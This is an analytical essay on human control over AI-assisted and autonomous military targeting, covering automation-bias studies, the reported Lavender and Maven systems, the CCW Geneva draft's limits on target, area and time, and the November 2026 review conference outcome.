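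In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages appear to be shares of all trials, including those in which the algorithm was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjustment for practice scores, AI background and other differences.

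The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, whereas the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

This is encouraging, but it does not establish that military training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers, 45 per cent of those invited, and received a small amount of course credit. They took the test three years after the civilians and did much better in the practice rounds, getting 77 per cent right compared with the civilians' 52 per cent. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores but did not determine the cause. They also had no way to measure errors of omission, the kind a bored operator on a long watch is most likely to make.

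Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in roughly 45 per cent of trials. That figure is hard to interpret, so I would be cautious about it.

The number of trials equals the total number of easier rounds with an algorithm, including those in which the algorithm agreed with the respondent. A respondent who was right at first and kept her answer may therefore count as having rejected correct advice.

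In both experiments the adviser only named the aircraft. The language-model agents that Davidovic describes also choose and interpret the evidence, so an officer who doubts their conclusion may have no other evidence to check it against.

### Lavender and the war in Iran

Software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon, because a person still approves each attack. It is relevant here because many definitions of human control rely on that approval. If officers approve nearly every name on a list without looking at the evidence, the software in effect selects the targets.

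In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in two Israeli publications, +972 and Local Call, that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Meyer (2024) summarises the claims in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how closely their data, such as phone records and social media connections, matched those of known militants. At one point its list held as many as 37,000 people. According to the sources, intelligence officers knew that Lavender was only 90 per cent accurate but usually checked little more than whether the target was a man.

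Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces a passage reporting that officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence, and that one source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing. At that rate, an officer working without a break would approve 180 targets an hour. If one in ten was wrongly identified, 18 of those people would not be militants. If two of the 18 were women, checking the target's sex would save them but let the other 16 attacks go ahead. The check could not detect the most likely mistake, targeting a civilian man whose phone records resemble a fighter's.

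The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied much of this in a statement to the *Guardian*. They said they use no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. Under their directives, analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions, and each strike requires its own assessment of civilian harm.

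Neither account is easy to verify. Abraham's report relied on six unnamed intelligence sources, as The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* notes. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems. Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation of December 2024, think the reports of approvals within seconds were probably incorrect. On their reading, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had decided to accept. If so, the problem was the commanders' policy rather than officers trusting a machine too much.

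The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to, because the IDF's statement describes what its directives require, while the sources describe what they say officers did. On the international law blog Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) separately finds that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. A longer check would not correct these problems unless the officer had better data to check against.

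If the 20-second figure is accurate, the army chose that pace. A Patriot crew has a minute because a missile is on its way, but most people on a list of 37,000 names pose no such immediate threat. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check the list in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, or a year's work for about three officers. An army at war could spare that time for most of the names, though some targets would move before an officer had finished checking them.

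The United States has used targeting software in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Bloomberg report from the first week of March, write that US Central Command extensively used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps to identify targets. Information reportedly reached senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets quickly.

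Before that war, 20 people in an American army corps had used Maven to match a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the number of targets stayed the same, each person would be responsible for about 100 times as many. The software does much of the collecting and sorting that used to occupy the staff, so scrutiny of each target need not fall by the same factor, but far fewer people are left who might happen to know that a building has become a school. The reports on Iran concern speed and do not establish how long anyone spent on each target, how many recommendations commanders rejected or how many were wrong.

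### What might help

The Geneva draft includes duties to train operators and reduce automation bias, but it is unclear which measures would work. One option is to redesign what the operator sees. After Flight 655, seven years of research led the US Navy to change the Aegis displays, which removed some obvious sources of error. Bode and Watts add that specialists still doubt whether even the best crew could handle so much data under stress. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. So it may help more to show an officer the original video than to have the software explain its score, provided she has time to watch it.

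The West Point results give some support to training, as does the finding that people with the most background in AI relied on the algorithm less. The Patriot's history is less encouraging. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to its courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the courses were not much longer and that soldiers still moved on before becoming proficient. Crews also still made similar mistakes in tests, he wrote, especially when events departed from the script. He wants crews to practise on hard cases they have not seen before. Simulators can provide some of these, but the most extreme are difficult to reproduce.

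Slower approval has the least evidence behind it. Putting the Patriot launchers on standby was an attempt to slow approval, and that arrangement contributed to the loss of the F-18. No more Patriots were launched in that campaign after the Air Force's later restrictions, so the restrictions prevented further accidents but did not show whether crews with more time would decide better. They would also have been too slow for many ballistic missiles. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds varied both the time limit and the amount of hidden detail, so the effect of time cannot be isolated.

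More time is most likely to help when the officer can use it to look at something other than the machine's output. If she watched a drone's live video for ten minutes, she might see that the man on the list is a paramedic. If she had only his score, she would probably know no more after ten minutes than after 20 seconds.

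## The Geneva draft: human control through limits on target, area and time

An officer can make most of her decisions about a strike before launch. Ten minutes of live video would help her judge it, but she can't get that if the munition has no data link or an incoming missile is twenty seconds away. She can instead decide in advance what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times, and then let it select targets within those limits. A careful commander might already use a Harpy this way, and since 2024 governments have been trying in Geneva to make the practice a general rule.

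The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts text on lethal autonomous weapons for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2023 the CCW's members asked it to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty or something weaker. The Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a *rolling text* that he revised between rounds of talks.

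The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) sets out human control through limits in some detail. It records only provisional agreement, on the understanding that no part is final until everything is agreed.

### Which weapons the draft covers

The December text covers any combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon is covered even if a person has set its target parameters, so a Harpy still counts after an officer loads it with the signals of hostile radars. The word "lethal" barely narrows the scope, because the text also covers weapons used only to injure people or destroy objects.

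The Group dropped "identify" from the definition in May 2025 and restored it alongside "select" and "engage" in December, as Sari recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Because "and" joins the three verbs, a government could argue that a weapon falls outside the definition if a person performs just one of the tasks, even nominally. For example, a soldier might confirm that the shapes on a screen are vehicles while the machine selects which one to hit. Sari would go back to "select and engage" and treat identification as part of selection. He adds that neither task is ever fully automated, since people choose the target criteria, build the profile and set how close a match must be.

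By September 2026 the definition depended on what a weapon "is capable of", and a further sentence excluded weapons whose targets people had already determined, either singly or as a "specific group of targets". A group can change after a person chooses it, which is also a problem for Scharre and Horowitz's definition. For example, a fourth radar may have joined the three that an officer photographed before she launched her Harpies. Ireland objected that an operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer and farther a weapon operates, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial, automatic transcript of the talks. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", which would make clear that a person had picked each one.

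The chair kept his wording but read out an understanding of it on 4 September, hours before the Group adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that the people who plan or carry out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for instance as a particular formation. A category within which the machine picks its own targets does not count. So "the three radars in this photograph" is a specific group, but "hostile radars in this valley" is not. This understanding closes much of the loophole, though it doesn't address Ireland's point about time.

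### The five measures

The December text states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. It doesn't define the phrase. Instead it lists measures that states should take, and allows for others:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon. A human assesses the legal obligations, especially as they concern the effects of the weapon's identifying, selecting and engaging, and gives due regard to ethical considerations.
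- The people responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. To that end they restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself.
- The weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
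- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.
- The weapon operates within a defined perimeter, and its users restrict it to military objects.

Each restriction in the second measure addresses a different way an attack can go wrong. Limiting the types of target reduces the number of things the weapon can mistake for a target. A library of only missile-guidance radar signals is less likely to match the radar at a civilian airport than a library of every military radar signal in the region. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) proposed building a framework of rules around such limits. Any weapon that finds its own targets needs a target profile, and operators rely on the profile to understand what the weapon can do, so states could regulate what profiles may contain.

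A time limit keeps the officer's knowledge from going out of date. If she surveyed the valley this morning, a munition that searches for ten minutes will probably find it much as she saw it, but by evening a family may have camped beside the radar. A limit on area reduces the number of things the weapon comes across, and a limit on engagements restricts the damage a fault can do before a person looks at the results. A single Harpy can attack only once because it destroys itself in the attack, so an engagement limit matters more for a drone with several missiles or for forty munitions launched together.

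The rule on mission parameters stops the weapon from overriding the other limits. Without it, a drone that found no radar in its search area could move on to the next valley, or could learn during the mission that trucks near radars are worth attacking. But the word "significantly" is open to interpretation. In September the chair adopted the term "material" throughout the text because, according to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, he found words like "substantially" ambiguous, though a military lawyer may find "material" no easier to apply.

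The deactivation measure in the December text is looser than what ICRAC wanted. ICRAC wanted a way to abort every attack, but the text also accepts a weapon that switches itself off. A Harpy with no data link could comply by crashing harmlessly when its time ran out. This limits how long the munition can search, but it would not stop the attack if the target radar drove into a town after five minutes.

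### What a smaller area changes

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the limits can achieve. Say that a weapon searching for radars over farmland inspects 20 civilian objects, such as weather radars and radio masts, and that it mistakes each one for a target with a probability of 1 per cent. The chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.99^20, so the chance of at least one mistake is:

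1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18, or 18 per cent.

If the officer lets the same weapon search four times the area, and civilian objects are just as densely spread there, it inspects 80 of them. The chance of at least one mistake is then 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55 per cent, although the weapon is as accurate as before. More time can have the same effect. If 20 civilian vehicles an hour pass through the search area, a weapon that stays for four hours instead of one will inspect 80 vehicles instead of 20.

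The calculation assumes that the weapon inspects each object once, that the error rate is the same for every object, and that one mistake does not change the chance of another. It also assumes that the weapon attacks whatever it misidentifies and keeps searching afterwards.

A cap of one engagement changes the last assumption, so the weapon can now hit at most one civilian object. If the area contains no real radar, the chance that it hits one is still 55 per cent, because the cap does not prevent the first mistake. The expected number of wrongful attacks falls only from 0.8 to 0.55.

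The cap helps more if the area contains a real target. Suppose there is also one enemy radar, which the weapon always recognises and is equally likely to reach at any point in its search. Destroying the radar will often end the mission before the weapon makes a mistake, so the chance of hitting a civilian object falls from 55 to about 31 per cent.

A cap on engagements matters most when mistakes have a common cause. A software fault might, on one day in a hundred, make every radio mast look like a radar. If all 80 objects are masts, an uncapped weapon with enough ammunition would attack all of them that day, while a weapon capped at one engagement would attack one. Shrinking the area would not make the fault less likely, so a limit on area works best against independent errors.

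Limits also make a weapon less useful militarily. If nobody knows where a radar is, a weapon restricted to a quarter of the area has roughly a quarter of the chance of finding it. The officer may respond by launching four weapons into four adjoining areas, which leaves the civilians no safer than one large search would. The December text partly addresses this with a request that states limit the scale of the whole operation as well as what each weapon does.

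### Testing and training

An officer can choose sensible limits only if she has some idea of the weapon's error rate. Under the December text, states should test the weapons, including in realistic simulations of their use, and train operators and commanders to understand what the weapons can and cannot do. States should also try to prevent biased data and automation bias, though the text doesn't specify how.

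Low error rates take a lot of testing to establish. A weapon that makes a mistake in 1 per cent of cases would still pass 300 independent tests in a row about one time in 20. An army would need roughly 300 tests without an error before it could be fairly confident that the rate was below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 for a rate of 0.1 per cent. Even then, success on a desert range would be little evidence of how the weapon would perform in farmland full of radio masts.

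Some weapons are harder to test than others. Sari compares the Harpy with the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael. In one mode, the bomb learns what a type of target looks like before the strike, then compares its camera images with what it learned. It uses visible features as a proxy for the facts that make an object a lawful target. The radar signal that the Harpy detects is close to being such a fact, but the outline of a truck is not, and camouflage or bad weather may affect how well the bomb recognises it. The same limits on area and time may be adequate for the Harpy but too loose for the SPICE-250.

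### Prohibit some, restrict the rest

The draft prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the others, which diplomats call a *two-tier approach*. The December text prohibits using autonomous weapons that by nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or for any other reason cannot be used in compliance with IHL. It also prohibits using any whose "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. Armies may use the remaining weapons in accordance with IHL and should apply the five measures.

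The clause on effects requires that a weapon's users be able to both anticipate its effects and limit them. Users cannot anticipate the effects of a munition whose software behaves in ways nobody can foresee. If a well-understood munition circles over a city until something matches its target profile, they may be able to anticipate its effects but not limit them. The test depends on the circumstances, so the same Harpy can be lawful over a desert and prohibited over a city. The officer may be able to make a prohibited use permissible by setting tighter limits.

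The prohibitions add little to existing law. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the clause on effects puts IHL's existing rules against indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practical form. That has some value, because it gives reviewers of new weapons a specific question to answer. But a state that believes its weapons comply with IHL would have no reason to give any of them up. Most of what might be new is in the second tier, where the December text only sets out what states "should" do.

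### From a prohibition to a list of measures

The control clause was stronger in the 2024 drafts, which prohibited using autonomous weapons without adequate human control. An army that did so would have broken the rule even if the weapon hit only lawful targets. Under the December text, control is a means of complying with the law, so the same army could argue that it had complied by other means. In Horowitz and Scharre's terms, the Group moved from something like the maximalist reading of meaningful human control to the modest one.

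Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the idea of limiting target types, duration and scope to the Group's 2023 report. The limits remained in the next rolling text, which the chair issued on 5 June 2026 and put into a draft final report on 7 July. According to Human Rights Watch's statement to the Group on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the draft's control paragraph still included a responsible chain of command, operational limits, a guarantee that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and a means of deactivating the weapon. The paragraph no longer included the restriction to military objects.

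In the last week, on 3 September, the chair also removed a paragraph under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which implies a treaty, while he feared that "should" would weaken obligations that states already have. The Group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus. The official date is 4 September, but the chair had proposed stopping the clock, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

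The adopted report still defines the weapons, prohibits some uses and affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. The chair presented it to states the following week and said that it also specifies how people exercise that control (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The cuts listed by Human Rights Watch removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

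The last of these cuts weakens control through limits the most, because an officer cannot choose a safe search area for a weapon whose behaviour she cannot predict. The July draft had required a weapon's functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Sari saw this as the threshold for handing a task to a machine, because the operator must be able to anticipate how the system will perform and account for it afterwards.

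According to the chair, the report still requires that people *can* understand how the weapons are used and what effects to expect. On 3 September he had softened an earlier wording, which called on states to ensure that people do understand, saying that understanding is difficult to ensure. He is right that it is difficult, but the new wording could be satisfied by providing a manual, even if nobody reads it. It might also have been satisfied in 2003, when a tactical director who could have understood the Patriot's automatic mode gave the order that launched a missile at an American F-18.

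Human Rights Watch had asked the Group to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In presenting the report, however, the chair spoke of "control and human judgment", an order that would let a government argue that a machine may exercise the control. Human Rights Watch also reports that the final text now covers only IHL rather than international law in general. The chair's description, "international law applicable in armed conflict", is slightly broader. Under either description, the text offers little on police and border guards, to whom Asaro's due process argument applies most strongly.

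Some changes weakened the text, but the paragraph on legal reviews of new weapons became stronger. The December version said states "should" conduct these reviews, and by the evening of the adoption the paragraph said "must". Türkiye stated for the record that it understood "must" to reflect only the obligations each state already has. The report is not legally binding. It recommends that the CCW's review conference endorse the elements and decide what happens next, and in November that conference agreed to more talks without a firm commitment to restrict the weapons.

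### What the Red Cross would add

In August the ICRC urged states to adopt the July draft, which it called a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. It also objected that the draft neither banned autonomous weapons that target people nor limited other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, and it proposed a clause to address each omission.

Its proposed ban includes developing and using any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or any system whose target profile otherwise represents people. The first part closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the landmine treaty. The second would probably cover a weapon that searches for a fighter's phone signal.

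The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which a weapon that targets people would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. The victims could be civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Limits on target, area and time do little to reduce this risk, because a wounded soldier may be lying inside even the smallest search area in the first minute, still in the uniform that matches the target profile. The ICRC also expects weapons built for war to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. This is a weaker argument against a particular attack, but it is a reason to ban development as well as use.

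The other clause would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, whose status does not depend on how they are being used at the time. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their use or location. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A shorter search makes the weapon less likely to hit the bus after it has stopped being a lawful target.

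The restriction would put armies at a disadvantage against the many fighters who travel in civilian pickup trucks and store shells in ordinary warehouses, because autonomous weapons could no longer attack those targets. A person could still choose them, so the disadvantage would arise mainly where jamming prevents that. The clause also would not protect people near a target, since a tank parked outside a clinic is still military by nature. The limits on area and time would have to protect them.

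The chair mentioned neither clause when he summarised the adopted report. Human Rights Watch also wanted a ban on targeting people, but had told the Group that this could wait for treaty negotiations.

### How much of Asaro's requirement survives

In 2012 Asaro wanted a considered human decision before each use of lethal force. The Geneva negotiators kept his distinction between a person choosing the target and a machine choosing it, but used it to identify weapons that need extra rules rather than weapons that states should ban. As Sari points out, a two-tier approach would make no sense if every weapon within the definition were unlawful. By adopting that approach, the Group rejected a ban on the whole class.

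The December text requires "assessment of legal obligations by a human", and whether any of the decision is left to a human depends partly on how one reads that phrase. It could mean that a human must make every legal assessment, which is close to the ICRC's view. Sari thinks it can only mean that a human answers for the assessment, even if a machine does part of it. His reason is that nobody can verify a particular target until the weapon has found it.

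Sari sees three ways to handle assessments that remain after launch. The weapon can hand control back to a person, make the assessment itself, or break off the attack whenever it would need a judgement it cannot make. Breaking off fits best with control through limits, because people decide in advance which situations the weapon cannot judge. It would also solve the problem of the radar that drives into a town, provided the weapon could detect the town, which a Harpy that senses only radar signals could not. Sari warns that such a weapon would have to break off often, since even expected damage to a civilian building calls for a proportionality judgement.

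If the limits are tight enough, Asaro's requirement and the Geneva text differ little. An officer who sends one munition for ten minutes over a valley she has just surveyed, against one type of radar, has nearly decided on a particular attack. But the December text contains no numbers, so the limits could be a whole province and a week. The main obstacle to such loose limits is the requirement that the people responsible be able to adequately anticipate and control the effects, and each army would decide for itself what is adequate. Article 36's rule against moving from one attack to the next without a new human judgement would have been stricter than a cap on engagements, which can be set at forty.

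When the target is a person, limits on target, area and time meet almost none of Asaro's requirement. An officer can restrict a weapon to enemy soldiers on one hillside for ten minutes, with no more than five attacks, without anyone considering whether the people it attacks should die. By 2025 Asaro had accepted regulated autonomous attacks on objects that are military by nature, but he still defended a prohibition on autonomous attacks on people. The Geneva text omits this prohibition unless it includes the ICRC's two clauses, which would bring it close to his position.

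## What states want, and what they decided in November 2026

The Geneva text, including the ICRC's two clauses, can become law only if governments agree to a treaty. Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons need new law, whether new rules should be binding, and what a human must do when a machine selects the target. A government's answer to one question does not predict its answer to another. Britain, for example, accepts that people must stay involved in the use of such weapons but has resisted a treaty that would require this.

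### Is new law needed?

Russia and the United States think existing law is enough, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in March (*Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, 2026). Russia repeated the argument at the CCW's review conference in November. According to the legal news site Jurist, it also cited its 2024 working paper, where it argued that the Geneva experts must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Israel takes a similar view of the law and adds that more precise machines could spare civilians. India has called a binding instrument premature, which leaves open whether one might be needed later.

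Most governments at the conference replied that nobody had designed the laws of war for automated targeting decisions. In den Bosch, the experts' chair, told Reuters that some states see an accountability gap because the law puts obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. That is not a strong reason for new rules by itself, since the commander who launches a Harpy has those obligations whether or not a machine finds the radar. A better reason is that governments read the existing law differently. One may think Article 57 forbids sending a munition over farmland if nobody can recall it, while another thinks it only requires care before launch. Both can sincerely say that existing law is enough, and repeating that IHL applies will not settle which reading is right.

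By late 2025, 42 parties to the CCW were ready to start negotiating new rules. In a working paper that the United Nations (2025) published that November, they called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument". France, Germany and Pakistan signed the paper, but Britain, China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States did not.

### Should it bind?

The paper was easier to sign because an "instrument" can be a treaty or a political declaration. A year later, its signatories wanted different things. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating, within a year, a binding protocol (a treaty attached to the CCW). France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany for an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, according to Politico's reporting as summarised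 in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). A hybrid could, for example, make the prohibitions binding and treat training and testing as good practice.

The United States and Russia prefer voluntary guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

Governments can revise guidelines as the technology changes, and may accept stricter wording if nobody can enforce it. But an officer who ignores a guideline breaks no law, and a state that finds one inconvenient in wartime can drop it immediately.

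Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups launched in 2013, wants a treaty that guarantees human control over the use of force and prohibits autonomous weapons that target people. Before the conference, it called for a one-year deadline. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that the coalition said states should reject a mandate for anything less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources". Løvold writes for Lex International, which also campaigns for a treaty.

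### What must a human do?

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify when they must exercise that judgement. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States said the appropriate level varies between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. On this view, an officer can exercise judgement by choosing where and when to launch a Harpy.

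The directive relies mainly on procedure. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before the armed forces develop it. Among other things, they check that it will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended and that, if it can't, it will stop or ask for further instructions. They review it again before it enters service. Supervised defences of ships and bases, such as Aegis, are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The requirements on time and area resemble the Geneva limits, and they already apply to weapons. But the Pentagon can rewrite the directive, and other governments have no right to object.

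In early 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that the models were not yet reliable enough. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contracts that permitted any lawful use, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's terms were stricter than the directive, which permits such weapons after review. But a supplier's refusal is a weak substitute for law, because the customer can go to another supplier. In October the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

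Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose the form it takes. Britain favours "context-appropriate human involvement", which can occur at any stage from design to use. Israel, like the United States, prefers to speak of human judgement. None of these governments would require a person to approve each target. The 42 signatories of the working paper endorsed "context-appropriate human judgement and control" rather than a rule about individual attacks, which put them closer to these governments than campaigners may want.

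China would require more than the United States in one respect. In 2022 it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and proposed prohibiting the latter. Under China's definition, an acceptable weapon stays under human control, and people can suspend it at any time. A Harpy without a data link could not meet that condition.

### How a definition can serve a state's interests

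The Harpy would not be unacceptable either. China gives five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

- **Lethality.** It carries enough of a payload to kill.
- **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- **No way to terminate.** Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate effect.** It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
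- **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must have all five, as the wording suggests, the class is almost empty. The Harpy falls outside it because it attacks only things that emit a certain kind of signal and does not learn. Adding an off switch would take even a far more advanced weapon out of the class. A weapon that killed regardless of its target would already be illegal under Additional Protocol I. China can therefore support a ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to want.

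Britain did something similar for years. Its military doctrine reserved "autonomous" for systems that can understand higher-level intent, which no machine could do at the time, so ministers could truthfully promise never to build autonomous weapons while the armed forces developed machines that other countries would have called autonomous. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition for differing from those of most other governments. Language models can now interpret a commander's intent reasonably well, so the definition no longer excludes machines as reliably as it did.

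Russia has proposed a definition that covers fully autonomous unmanned systems "other than ordnance". Loitering munitions are arguably ordnance, and Russian forces have used many of them in Ukraine, so the definition might exclude the weapons most relevant to that war.

Governments can also favor broad definitions out of self-interest. Panama has no army, so it would lose nothing from a treaty that covered every weapon able to select a target. Countries that fear attack by such weapons but cannot afford to develop them would gain from a wide ban. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for Belgium, a NATO member, or Brazil, which has a sizeable arms industry. But a government's motive for a definition does not determine whether the definition is good. China's definition would be a bad one even if China had no weapons, because it leaves out nearly every system that raises the problem.

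### Four years of votes

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on each draft first, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later. The table gives the First Committee's votes.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
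| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The full Assembly adopted the first three resolutions by 152 votes to 4, 166 to 3 and 164 to 6. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records the third vote.

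The resolutions have become more demanding. The first, which Austria and 43 co-sponsors tabled, according to the ICRC, stressed the urgency of the problem and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. In 2025 the UN General Assembly called on the CCW's parties to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The draft that the First Committee approved on 29 October 2026 called on them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Support has nonetheless stayed at around 160 votes. The United States first voted against a resolution in 2025. India voted against the first one but has not voted against any since.

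The votes overstate support for a treaty, because a government can vote to negotiate an "instrument" and still want it to be voluntary. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a better figure, counted halfway through the November conference. Even 98 is probably too high, because Jurist describes those states as either supporting a legally binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

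### The conference of 16 to 21 November

The CCW's parties review the convention about every five years, and the Seventh Review Conference had to decide what would follow the experts' report. In June the ICRC (2026) had asked states to use the conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol.

The seven states wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee dealing with the mandate, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. His proposal kept the essential point, that states would negotiate a treaty.

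The first obstacle was procedural. Organisations that are not parties to the CCW, including the European Union, had long been allowed to speak at its meetings. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported the day before the conference that diplomats expected Russia to object. On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026). The conference could not formally begin its work without adopting an agenda, so delegates carried on in informal sessions while observers stayed outside.

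Foulkes (2026) reported in NPR's *Killer robots: U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* that the United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines. A clear majority preferred Schialer's plan for a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

The plan did not survive the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the fullest account of how its wording changed:

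1. By Thursday evening every operative part was in square brackets, which diplomats put around words they have not agreed on. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". The text would mainly have clarified or codified existing law and developed new rules only "where necessary".
2. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is itself a framework to which states attach protocols.
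3. During the night this became a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same thing without the presumption.
4. At around 2:00 on Saturday the screen showed a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
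5. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Negotiators announced the compromise at about 4:30. The Group of Governmental Experts is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Jurist, which links to the draft final document, reports that states will wait until the drafting is finished to decide whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. According to Politico, the decision places the instrument under international humanitarian law and does not mention a legally binding instrument.

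The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had presided, called this "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described the outcome as a significant achievement but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short.

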